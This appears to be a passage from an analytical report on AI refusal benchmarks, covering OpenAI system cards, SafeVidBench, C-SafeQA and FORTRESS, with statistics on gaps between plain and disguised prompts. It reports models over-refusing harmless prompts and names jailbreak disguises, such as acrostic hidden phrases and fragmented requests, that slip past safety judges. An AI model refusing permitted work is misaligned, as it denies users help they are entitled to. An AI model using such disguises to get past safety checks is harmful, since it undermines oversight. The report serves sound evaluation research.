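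OpenAI describes the challenging set only as more difficult. It doesn't say whether people or models wrote the requests, or what makes them harder than the standard ones. The set covers only five of the 12 categories, but that explains very little of GPT-4o's lower score. On those five categories, GPT-4o averaged 97% in the standard set, slightly below its average on the rest, and 70% in the challenging set. Its largest fall was on sexual exploitation, from 97% to 48.3%.

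Parts of the challenging set seem to be small. The scores on sexual content involving minors are consistent with a total of 58 requests, so the gap between o1 (87.9%) and o1-mini (94.8%) would be only four responses. Scores on the challenging set differed clearly between GPT-4o and the o1 models, but only slightly among the o1 models.

#### Other hard tests in the same card

OpenAI also tested the models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, it took the 200 conversations whose last user message got the highest score from its automatic content filter. GPT-4o responded safely to 94.5% of them. Messages that a filter rates as very harmful are probably quite open about the harm, so real conversations don't necessarily make a hard test.

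In another test, OpenAI added publicly known jailbreaks to requests from the standard set, and GPT-4o's safety rate was 100% after rounding. The rate was 86% on jailbreaks collected from human red-teaming. This is weak evidence that people write better attacks, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept every human attempt or only the ones that had worked on some model.

GPT-4o did far worse on StrongREJECT, where OpenAI counted only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. It scored 22%, and o1 scored 72%. As with S-Eval, the most effective known attacks can still work even when the average success rate is very low.

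### Why OpenAI replaced the standard set

OpenAI used the same two sets in its card for o3 and o4-mini. It introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), which covers a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI wrote that recent models scored almost perfectly on the standard set, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the standard set soon.

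The Production Benchmarks are a newer set of conversations that resemble real use of OpenAI's products. Like the standard set, they cover several languages, but their conversations usually have many turns. ChatGPT agent scored 100% in six of the standard set's eight categories, and 98.8% and 99.6% in the other two, which concern personal data. On the Production Benchmarks, its scores ranged from 80.3% on threatening harassment to 98.9% on extremism.

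Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave scores on both sets for two new models with downloadable weights and two older models. The table combines the scores from the three cards. Its figures for the 2025 cards are simple averages of the category scores, because OpenAI published no overall score.

| Model | Card | Harder set used | Standard set (%) | Harder set (%) | Gap (points) |
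| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | o1, 2024 | Challenging | 99 | 71.3 | 28 |
| o1 | o1, 2024 | Challenging | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| o1-preview | o1, 2024 | Challenging | 99.5 | 93.4 | 6 |
| o1-mini | o1, 2024 | Challenging | 99 | 93.2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-oss, 2025 | Production | 99.1 | 81.2 | 17.9 |
| o4-mini | gpt-oss, 2025 | Production | 98.7 | 82.6 | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss, 2025 | Production | 98.0 | 84.8 | 13.2 |
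| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss, 2025 | Production | 99.4 | 88.2 | 11.2 |
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Production | 99.8 | 90.0 | 9.8 |

Every model in the table scored at least 98% on the standard set. The five results from 2025 span less than two points on that set and almost nine on the harder Production Benchmarks.

Among the four models in the gpt-oss card, GPT-4o fell from second on the standard set to last on the harder Production Benchmarks, and gpt-oss-20b rose from last to second. A developer choosing between those two by their standard scores would have picked GPT-4o, which did worse on realistic conversations.

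Results on the standard set could still point to possible weaknesses in particular categories. On sexual content involving minors, gpt-oss-20b scored 97.1%, while GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b both scored 100%. These scores are consistent with a total of slightly over 100 requests, so gpt-oss-20b gave about three unsafe responses and the other two models gave none. The difference could be due to chance, but a developer would want to look at those failures. OpenAI no longer publishes such results in its system cards.

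#### What makes the production conversations harder

The Production Benchmarks have 11 categories and the standard set has eight, but the extra categories don't account for the gap. Three categories have the same name in both sets: sexual content involving minors, help with violent crime, and help with non-violent crime. Across these three, the four models in the gpt-oss card scored between 17 and 28 points lower on the Production Benchmarks, a larger drop than in their overall averages. Non-violent crime was the hardest category for all four models. In that category, gpt-oss-120b fell from 100% on the standard set to 69.2% on the Production Benchmarks, and GPT-4o fell from 98.3% to 57.3%.

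Adding known jailbreaks to plain requests had almost no effect on the same models' scores. OpenAI inserted jailbreaks from the research literature into requests from its refusal tests and scored the responses with the same graders. The averages for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models were less than one point below their standard averages. A harder set made by adding published jailbreaks to the standard requests would have been nearly as saturated as the standard set.

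The length of the conversations may explain some of the difficulty, since automated attacks in earlier studies worked better over several turns. Scores for one-turn versions of the same requests would show how much length matters, but OpenAI published none. The two sets also contain no matched pairs.

The newer Production Benchmarks seem to be harder than the challenging set of 2024 on crime and harassment, although GPT-4o's average was ten points higher on them. GPT-4o scored 10 to 15 points lower on the newer set in three of the four categories that the two sets share, and 23 points higher in the fourth, sexual content involving minors. Its lowest score on the challenging set was for sexual exploitation, a category that doesn't appear in the newer set under that name. The higher average therefore comes from the sexual content categories.

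### The newest card

OpenAI continued to use the Production Benchmarks in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. They are also the main refusal test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published in September 2026 with its most capable broadly released model.

According to the Astra card, which explains more fully how OpenAI made the set, OpenAI built it around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. This is a form of model-in-the-loop collection, so the set may be unfair to the models whose failures shaped it, as in the abuse datasets. OpenAI doesn't name those models, but if o3 was one of them, some of ChatGPT agent's eight-point lead over it could come from this selection of cases.

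People supplied at least some of the difficulty. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, OpenAI writes that it tested Astra on challenging requests drawn from production and from adversarial human red-teaming. Many of the requests therefore probably came from users of its products and from hired or volunteer attackers. But OpenAI calls the benchmark conversations "representative of" production examples, which leaves open whether they are the users' own words, edited copies or imitations written by a model.

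OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, on these tests. Two smaller models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about the same as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The Production Benchmarks therefore separate some successive models less clearly than they did in 2025. Either the smaller models have stopped getting much safer on these conversations, or scores are nearing the benchmark's ceiling.

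For Astra, OpenAI also used conversations about self-harm and violence in which the harmful purpose is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. SafeVidBench's annotators tried to do something similar within one question. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these sets.

#### Attacks written by models

Astra's jailbreak tests, by contrast, use prompts written by models. OpenAI told attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models, and built a fixed test set from the results. The scores are consistent with about 400 prompts for each of five kinds of risk. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 29% of these attacks and Astra refused 96%.

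OpenAI points out that the previous model's low score is expected, because the attackers targeted earlier models. Astra may also have had an advantage, because its training used prompts from some of the same attackers. To check for this, OpenAI had a separate attacker write half of each test and kept that attacker's prompts out of the training data.

The overall scores limit how much that advantage could matter. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, so even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of those from the unfamiliar one. The same calculation gives at least 94.6% for high-risk biology. Both minimums are far above GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the full tests, 59.0% and 5.8%. The evidence is weaker for GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity. It refused 79.8% overall, so its rate on unfamiliar attacks could be as low as 59.6%, barely above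 GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score.

OpenAI also let automated attackers read Astra's answers and adjust over several turns, as the people in the IH-Challenge study could. A model passes this test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker is allowed. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

#### Checking for over-refusal

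A test with images in the o1 system card shows how over-refusal can distort a comparison based only on harmful requests. GPT-4o gave a safe response to 99% of the harmful requests and o1 to 96%, but GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless requests, compared with 96% for o1.

In the Astra card, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra scored better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

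### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI keeps its refusal sets private for good reasons. A public set would soon end up in training data, and conversations based on real use might expose details about users. But this means outsiders can't check whether the prompts are really harmful, how many there are, or how many are near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter could show that AdvBench contains many near-duplicates only because it is public.

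Keeping a test private also doesn't prevent the developer itself from training on similar prompts. OpenAI guards against this in its jailbreak tests by using a separate attacker, but it describes no similar safeguard for the Production Benchmarks.

Another model grades the responses against OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI publishes the refusal scores without figures on how often this grader agrees with people. If the grader missed half of the unsafe responses, as GPT-4-Turbo apparently did in Yuan and colleagues' test, ChatGPT agent's true score on the Production Benchmarks would be about 80% rather than 90%. The grader might also mark safe responses as unsafe. An outside team could check for both errors by labeling a few hundred responses by hand.

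Scores from different companies aren't comparable because each company uses different prompts and decides for itself what counts as unsafe. For example, OpenAI's standard set in 2024 included a category for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. A developer that allows its model to give such advice would label it safe. Running a competitor's model on OpenAI's harder set wouldn't give a fair comparison either, because OpenAI built that set around its own models' failures.

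Even comparisons between OpenAI's own cards are unreliable. Between the o1 card and the gpt-oss card eight months later, GPT-4o's standard-set score rose from 95% to 100% on sexual content involving minors and from 97% to 100% on sexual exploitation. OpenAI may have updated the model, the grader or the prompts. It warns in the Astra card that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally compare only scores within one card. OpenAI reruns older models for each card, which makes comparisons within a card fairer, but it uses the models' latest versions instead of the original releases.

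Outsiders also can't tell which model a score describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines this problem in the system card for GPT-5, which gives safety scores by category for several variants. The card identifies the tested models only as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers who pay for access get dated versions, such as the one of August 7, 2025. An auditor who queries a dated version can't determine whether it produced the published scores. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict benchmarking by competitors, who include some of the people best equipped to check. OpenAI could identify the tested versions by printing their dates next to the scores, without revealing any prompts.

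## What the gap between two splits measures

A base–challenge gap is a single number, but the two splits usually differ in several ways at once. The harder prompts may have different authors from the plain ones, ask for slightly different things, or include only requests that some model got wrong. The table below compares ten harder sets on these points, two of which appear in this report for the first time. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced C-SafeQA, a Chinese text benchmark. People wrote most of its base queries, and templates, programs and models turned these into a harder set. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 500 disguised harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart.

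| Harder set | Author | Matched pairs | Target model used | Check on intent | Harmless controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeVidBench | People | Yes | None reported | None reported | No |
| Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages | People | No | Yes, a classifier | Not a rewrite | Ordinary chat messages |
| VLBreakBench | Model | Same requests, new pictures | Yes | Attack had to draw a harmful response | No |
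| S-Eval | Model, using known attacks | Yes | Only to filter the base set | Judge saw the base prompt | No |
| ROME | Model | Yes | No | A model compared each rewrite with its original | Safe records, not rewritten |
| Intent laundering | Model | Yes | Not in the first round | Judge saw a description of the original harm | No |
| Scale AI's human jailbreaks | People | Same goals | Yes, live | A reviewer and GPT-4o approved each success | No |
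| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | Probably users and red-teamers | No | Yes, earlier models | Not published | In separate tests |
| C-SafeQA | Templates, programs and models | Yes, but not public | None reported | Review of every rewrite | No |
| FORTRESS | People | No plain version | Yes, from several developers | Independent expert review | One per prompt |

SafeVidBench is the only one of these benchmarks in which people rewrote each prompt in a plain split. None of the ten has both matched pairs and a harmless version of each harder prompt.

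Each of C-SafeQA's 8,877 transformed queries comes from one of 538 base queries, but the identifiers that link them are private, so outsiders can't easily rebuild the pairs. The two sets also differ in form. Half of the base queries are questions and half are statements, but about 64% of the transformed queries come from statements because nine of the 21 transformations apply only to statements.

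### Separating the author from the disguise

Both the author and the wording change between SafeVidBench's splits. Crossing the two gives four cells:

| | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine author | SafeVidBench's base split; S-Eval's base set | S-Eval's attack set; C-SafeQA's transformed queries |
| Human author | Most of C-SafeQA's base queries; Dinan and colleagues' standard messages | SafeVidBench's challenge split; Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages |

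SafeVidBench fills only the machine-plain and human-disguised cells, so its gap can't separate the effect of a human author from the effect of disguise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 77% on the machine's plain questions and 60% on people's disguised ones. Its scores in the two empty cells could take many values:

- If it would score 77% on people's plain questions and 60% on a machine's disguised ones, disguise explains the whole fall and the author makes no difference.
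- If it would score 77% on people's plain questions but 74% on a machine's disguised ones, disguise works well only when people write it.
- If it would score 65% on people's plain questions, people write more effective questions even without disguise, and this accounts for 12 of the 17 points.

The published results fit all of these equally well.

C-SafeQA fills the two cells that SafeVidBench leaves empty, because its base queries are mostly human-written and its transformed queries are machine-written. The four models tested gave unsafe responses to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the base queries and between 11.68% and 30.05% of the transformed ones, so a large gap doesn't require human rewriting. Combining these results with SafeVidBench's wouldn't complete the comparison, though, because the two benchmarks use different languages, harms, models and judges, and only one has video.

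S-Eval and Dinan and colleagues both keep the author the same and change only the wording. But S-Eval disguises its prompts with jailbreaks that were already in circulation, while Dinan and colleagues' workers saw a classifier's label after every attempt. So neither shows how a person and a model would compare on the same task.

#### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could reuse SafeVidBench's clips and its 690 combinations of harm and scene. People and a model would each write two plain questions per combination, for a total of 2,760, working from the same clips, definitions and instructions. A person and the model would then each write a disguised version of every question. The researchers would assign the disguise techniques in advance so that people and the model used each one equally often. Both would be allowed the same number of drafts, and neither could test drafts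 on a target model.

Each tested model would answer 8,280 questions, and a judge who didn't know who or what wrote each question would label the responses. Comparing the two plain sets would show whether people write more effective questions than models to begin with. Comparing the two disguised versions of each question would show whether people are better at disguising questions. The experiment would need many human writers and more than one model, because otherwise the result could depend on one unusually good or bad writer.

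A cheaper version would add only one set, a machine rewriting of the existing 1,380 base questions. This would show whether human rewriting produces harder questions than machine rewriting, which a designer needs to know before paying annotators. It would not show whether people write better plain questions than machines do.

#### People also fix faulty prompts

Human work can add more than disguise. When building the 2,000 test cases for AI agents in *AGENT-SAFETYBENCH*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) first tried having GPT-4o write new cases directly. Those cases covered few topics, and many didn't clearly lead an agent towards unsafe behaviour.

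The researchers improved the instructions in two ways. They had three models invent 300 new settings and required GPT-4o to use one of them in each case. They also had GPT-4o write out the risky actions it expected, such as opening an email and then following an unknown link. This helped, but at least one of the researchers still reviewed each of the 2,000 cases and revised it where necessary. They then ran two models on every case, labeled the 4,000 results by hand, and corrected any cases they found unreasonable. They don't say what share of the cases needed changes, and 876 of the 2,000 came from older datasets, so we can't get an error rate for machine-written prompts from their account.

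Wang and colleagues do not describe any human review of SafeVidBench's base split. If it contains questions that no model would answer harmfully, the annotators who wrote the challenge split may have repaired them while rewriting. Suppose 5% of the base questions have this flaw and a model is safe on 60% of the rest. It would score 62% on the base split. Repairing the flawed questions would lower its score to 60%, creating a two-point gap even if the rewriting disguised nothing. Having people correct the base split before its questions are disguised would remove this effect.

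### Error bars for a gap

Wang and colleagues publish no error bars for SafeVidBench. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests tool-using agents, reports a 95% interval for each model's main failure rate, and readers can calculate similar intervals for SafeVidBench from its published scores.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe responses to 1,063 of the 1,380 base questions and 825 of the 1,380 challenge questions, a fall of 238 responses, or 17.25 points. If the two splits were independent samples, the standard error of the fall would be

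√(0.770 × 0.230 / 1,380 + 0.598 × 0.402 / 1,380) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 14 to 21 points.

But the splits consist of matched pairs, so the right calculation counts the questions on which the label changed. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the base response was safe, and *c* the number in which only the challenge response was safe. With *n* pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

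√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *b* − *c* is 238, but Wang and colleagues don't publish *b* or *c*. If rewriting never made a response safer, *c* is 0, *b* is 238, and the standard error is 1.0 points. If the model responded safely to the rewritten version of every question it had failed in plain form, *c* is 317, *b* is 555, and the standard error is 2.1 points. The actual standard error is probably below 1.7 points, because a model that fails on a plain question tends to fail on its disguised version too. Even if it were 2.1 points, the fall would be more than eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

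Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safe responses rose from 1,211 on the base split to 1,227 on the challenge split, or 1.16 percentage points. This is less than the standard error for independent samples, about 1.2 points. If the splits are treated as matched pairs, the standard error is between 0.3 and 1.3 points, depending on how many questions changed label. The rise is statistically significant only if 66 or fewer did. Claude failed on 169 base and 153 challenge questions, so at least 128 of the failures would have to be on the same questions. That much overlap is possible but seems unlikely after thorough rewriting.

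These calculations still treat different pairs as independent, although 46 questions share each scene and may also share a clip. Even a correlation of 0.02 within each scene would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 45 × 0.02), or about 1.4. Qwen's drop would still be much larger than the error, but small differences between models would become even less certain.

Publishing the label for every question would settle all of this. *SORRY-Bench* has released human labels for 7,200 individual responses, including responses to rewritten prompts. These labels cover less than 3% of the possible combinations of 450 prompts, 31 models and 19 conditions, so they probably contain few complete pairs. For SafeVidBench, four totals per model (safe on both, unsafe on both, safe to unsafe, and unsafe to safe) would alone be enough to calculate the paired error.

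### Points and ratios can disagree

The difference in percentage points between the two splits is how many more responses out of a hundred are unsafe on the challenge split than on the base split. Dividing the challenge failure rate by the base failure rate gives how many times as often a model fails there. The two measures can rank models differently.

| Model | Unsafe, base (%) | Unsafe, harder set (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
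| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SafeVidBench* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 22.97 | 40.22 | 17.25 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, untrained | 46.01 | 53.77 | 7.76 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, trained | 3.62 | 14.06 | 10.44 | 3.9 |
| *C-SafeQA* | | | | |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86 | 30.05 | 28.20 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35 | 24.87 | 21.53 | 7.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12 | 13.65 | 12.53 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93 | 11.68 | 10.75 | 12.6 |

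After safety training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score fell by 10.44 points from the base split to the challenge split, much less than the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which didn't have that training. But LLaVA's failure rate rose nearly fourfold, from 3.62% to 14.06%, while Qwen's less than doubled. The drop in points measures how many extra harmful responses disguised requests produce, while the ratio of failure rates measures how many times more likely an attacker is to succeed by disguising a request.

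The ratio of the challenge failure rate to the base failure rate can make a safer model look worse, because dividing by a small base rate gives a large ratio. Training cut LLaVA-NeXT-Video's failures on both splits, yet its ratio rose from 1.2 to 3.9. On C-SafeQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 has the lowest ratio of the four models only because it failed most often on the base queries.

Ratios are also unreliable when base failures are few. Qwen3.5's base failure rate of 0.93% is consistent with 5 failures out of 538, and one more would lower its ratio from 12.6 to about 10.5. The 95% interval for that ratio is roughly 5 to 30, compared with about 2.9 to 5.2 for the trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Yang and colleagues advise caution with their ratios for this reason, and treat the failure rate on the harder set and the gap in percentage points as more direct measures.

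### Does the rewritten request still ask for the same harm?

A gap measures the effect of disguise only if the disguised request is for the same thing as the original. The published checks on this are weaker than they look. ROME's student reviewers didn't rate whether a rewrite was still unsafe, and AutoBencher's raters found the prompts in its harder set milder. Yang and colleagues report that every transformed query was reviewed to check that it kept its meaning, but they don't say who reviewed the queries or how many failed.

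C-SafeQA also shows why preserving a request's words may not be enough. In one published example, the transformed query asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses talk of its dangers. The model translates it accurately, but the benchmark counts the response as unsafe because it repeats the message without a warning. Many people would consider this an ordinary translation. If such cases are common, part of C-SafeQA's gap comes from applying a strict rule about repeating content to requests that a model has little reason to refuse.

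The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by their resistance to jailbreaks, has labelers mark a response as "not jailbroken" if the attack distorted or oversimplified the attacker's goal. This prevents false successes, but it gives the model credit for resisting a request that was no longer harmful. A benchmark with matched pairs of prompts could instead drop the affected pair from the comparison.

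The better remedy is to have people who did not write the prompts check them blind, before any model answers them. A sample is enough to detect a serious problem. If reviewers find no loss of harm in 150 randomly chosen pairs, probably fewer than 2% of all pairs have that problem.

For each of Knight and colleagues' harmful prompts, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous response would contain. Using the same questions to score responses to both prompts in a matched pair would expose a weakened rewrite, because even a complete answer to the rewritten prompt would include few of the points they cover.

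### Does the judge make the same errors on both splits?

Yang and colleagues tested seven automatic safety judges on 37,660 responses from their four models. Three strong models supplied the reference labels, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Three human experts then checked samples, ranging from 20% of the unanimous cases to 80% of those where all three models disagreed. Models therefore produced most of the reference labels, and a harmful response that all of them missed would be labelled safe.

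On the transformed queries, the best judge detected 63.52% of the unsafe responses, and the worst detected 23.12%. Most judges still had an accuracy between 80% and 84%, but about 80% of the responses were safe, so a judge that labeled every response safe would have been nearly as accurate.

Yang and colleagues compared seven judges in seven categories of harm. In 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category, the judge disagreed with the reference labels more often after the queries were transformed. Disagreement was below 8% in 40 of the combinations on the base queries, but ranged from 14.2% to 23.6% for six of the judges on the transformed queries.

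Much of the rise in judges' disagreement with the reference labels could come from having more unsafe responses to miss, since these make up about 20% of the transformed set and only 2% of the base set. Llama Guard 4, for example, missed 57% of unsafe responses to transformed queries and wrongly flagged 8% of safe ones. If it had those error rates on both sets, it would disagree with the reference labels on about 9% of base responses and 18% of transformed ones. The rise therefore doesn't prove that disguising the queries confuses judges.

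The results for individual transformations are better evidence that disguise matters. Two transformations hide a phrase in the first characters of successive lines. They drew unsafe responses 91% and 70% of the time on average, more than any other transformation, but no judge detected more than about a quarter of those responses. Other transformations cause the opposite error. When a query splits its request into fragments for the model to reassemble, the middle-ranked judge wrongly flagged 42% of the safe responses. A judge's errors could therefore make a gap look too small or too large, depending on the disguise.

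#### What this does to a gap

Even a judge with equal error rates on both splits distorts the gap. If it detects a share *r* of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, the measured gap is (*r* − *f*) times the true gap. For Llama Guard 4, *r* − *f* is 0.43 − 0.08 = 0.35, so a true gap of 18 points would be measured as about 6 points.

Unequal errors can even change the direction of a small gap. Suppose that SafeVidBench's judge, GPT-4o, never flagged a safe response but detected 90% of unsafe responses on the base split and 70% on the challenge split. These rates are invented for illustration. The corrected gaps would be:

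| Model | Published gap (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.2 | 2.2 |

GPT-4o's apparent immunity to the rewriting would disappear. Claude would still show almost no gap, so its result depends much less on the judge.

Other work gives some reason to expect errors of this kind. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a model to restyle existing responses as stories without changing their content. The share of unsafe responses missed rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points for three judges, while a fourth became slightly stricter. SafeVidBench's annotators put some requests inside stories, and models may well have answered those with stories. GPT-4o's reliability as a judge is also doubtful in general. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 agent records for Agent-SafetyBench, and it was right on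 75.5%, compared with 91.5% for a small model they had trained for the task.

Other studies suggest that the problem varies by judge. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added text before or after 600 fixed responses and checked whether eight judges changed their labels. Most judges' labels barely changed, but a few judges had specific weaknesses. Telling GPT-4o mini to ignore tone made the attack on it about ten times less effective, so the instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge.

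Responses to plain requests aren't always easier to judge, either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, responses to plain requests were among the hardest to label, with one judge right on only 45% of them. However, the study labeled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so it can't show how much harm judges miss overall. This selection also leaves out most of the obvious refusals, so the judges would probably do better on a whole benchmark.

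The same study found that false alarms can make an attack look strong. An attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Adding judges didn't reliably fix the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

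#### Measuring the judge on each split

The remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from both splits, including some that the judge called safe. The *AI Security Leaderboard* does something similar by comparing its automatic evaluator with 600 human labels and reporting false alarms and missed successes separately for each kind of harm and each model. A benchmark with two splits should also report these errors by split. With 200 truly unsafe responses from each split, an estimated detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, small enough to reveal a difference like the one in the invented example above.

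Knight and colleagues gave three judge models the list of questions written for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with human labels, the vote had a precision of 92.03% and a recall of 93.94%. Their task differs too much from C-SafeQA's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that judge models can do well on disguised prompts when they are told exactly what to look for.

### A model that refuses everything

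A model that refuses every request has a safety rate of 100% on both splits and a gap of zero. On SafeVidBench, it would rank above every model that Wang and colleagues tested. Detecting this over-refusal requires harmless prompts, which Knight and colleagues included in FORTRESS.

The public part of FORTRESS has 500 harmful prompts: 180 about weapons, including chemical and biological ones; 132 about political violence and terrorism; and 188 about criminal and financial activities. Experienced red-teamers tested ideas on models from several developers in March and April 2025, then wrote the final prompts themselves. Using several developers' models is less unfair than selecting prompts against a single model. For each harmful prompt, the red-teamer also wrote a harmless one on a similar subject.

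A model gets two scores from 0 to 100, and lower is better for both. The risk score is the average percentage of the yes-or-no questions answered "yes" for its responses to harmful prompts, so a response that supplies half of the listed dangerous content scores 50. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Across 26 models, the average risk score was 42.35 and the average over-refusal score was 4.32.

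| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.60 |

(The abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal as 0.06, but a single refusal out of 500 would already be 0.2%.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, but it refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts, while o1 refused 26. Adding the two scores gives 35.9 for Claude and 26.9 for o1, so o1 does better if both kinds of error matter equally. But one detailed answer about a weapon could do more damage than many needless refusals. Publishing both scores lets readers choose their own weights.

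This casts some doubt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on SafeVidBench, where it was one of the three models whose scores didn't fall. Its score may have held steady partly because the model tends to refuse readily. But it still answered 78% of FORTRESS's harmless prompts, and the two benchmarks differ in medium and subject. Testing it on harmless questions about SafeVidBench's own clips would show how much caution contributed.

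FORTRESS's harmless prompts also have a weakness. In Knight and colleagues' example, the harmful prompt asks for a modernized account of a famous 1950 robbery, including how the thieves defeat current security systems. The harmless version asks only for an account of the robbery. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would refuse the elaborate harmful prompt and answer the plain harmless one, so it would look both safe and helpful.

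A benchmark can detect this only if it includes harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. Each SafeVidBench pair would become a set of four: the plain harmful question, its disguised version, a plain harmless question about the same clip, and a harmless question in the same kind of story or task list. A model that recognizes harm would refuse both harmful questions and answer both harmless ones. If it refused both disguised questions instead, its high challenge score would come from reacting to the disguise, and it would also refuse users who write stories or long lists of instructions for ordinary reasons.
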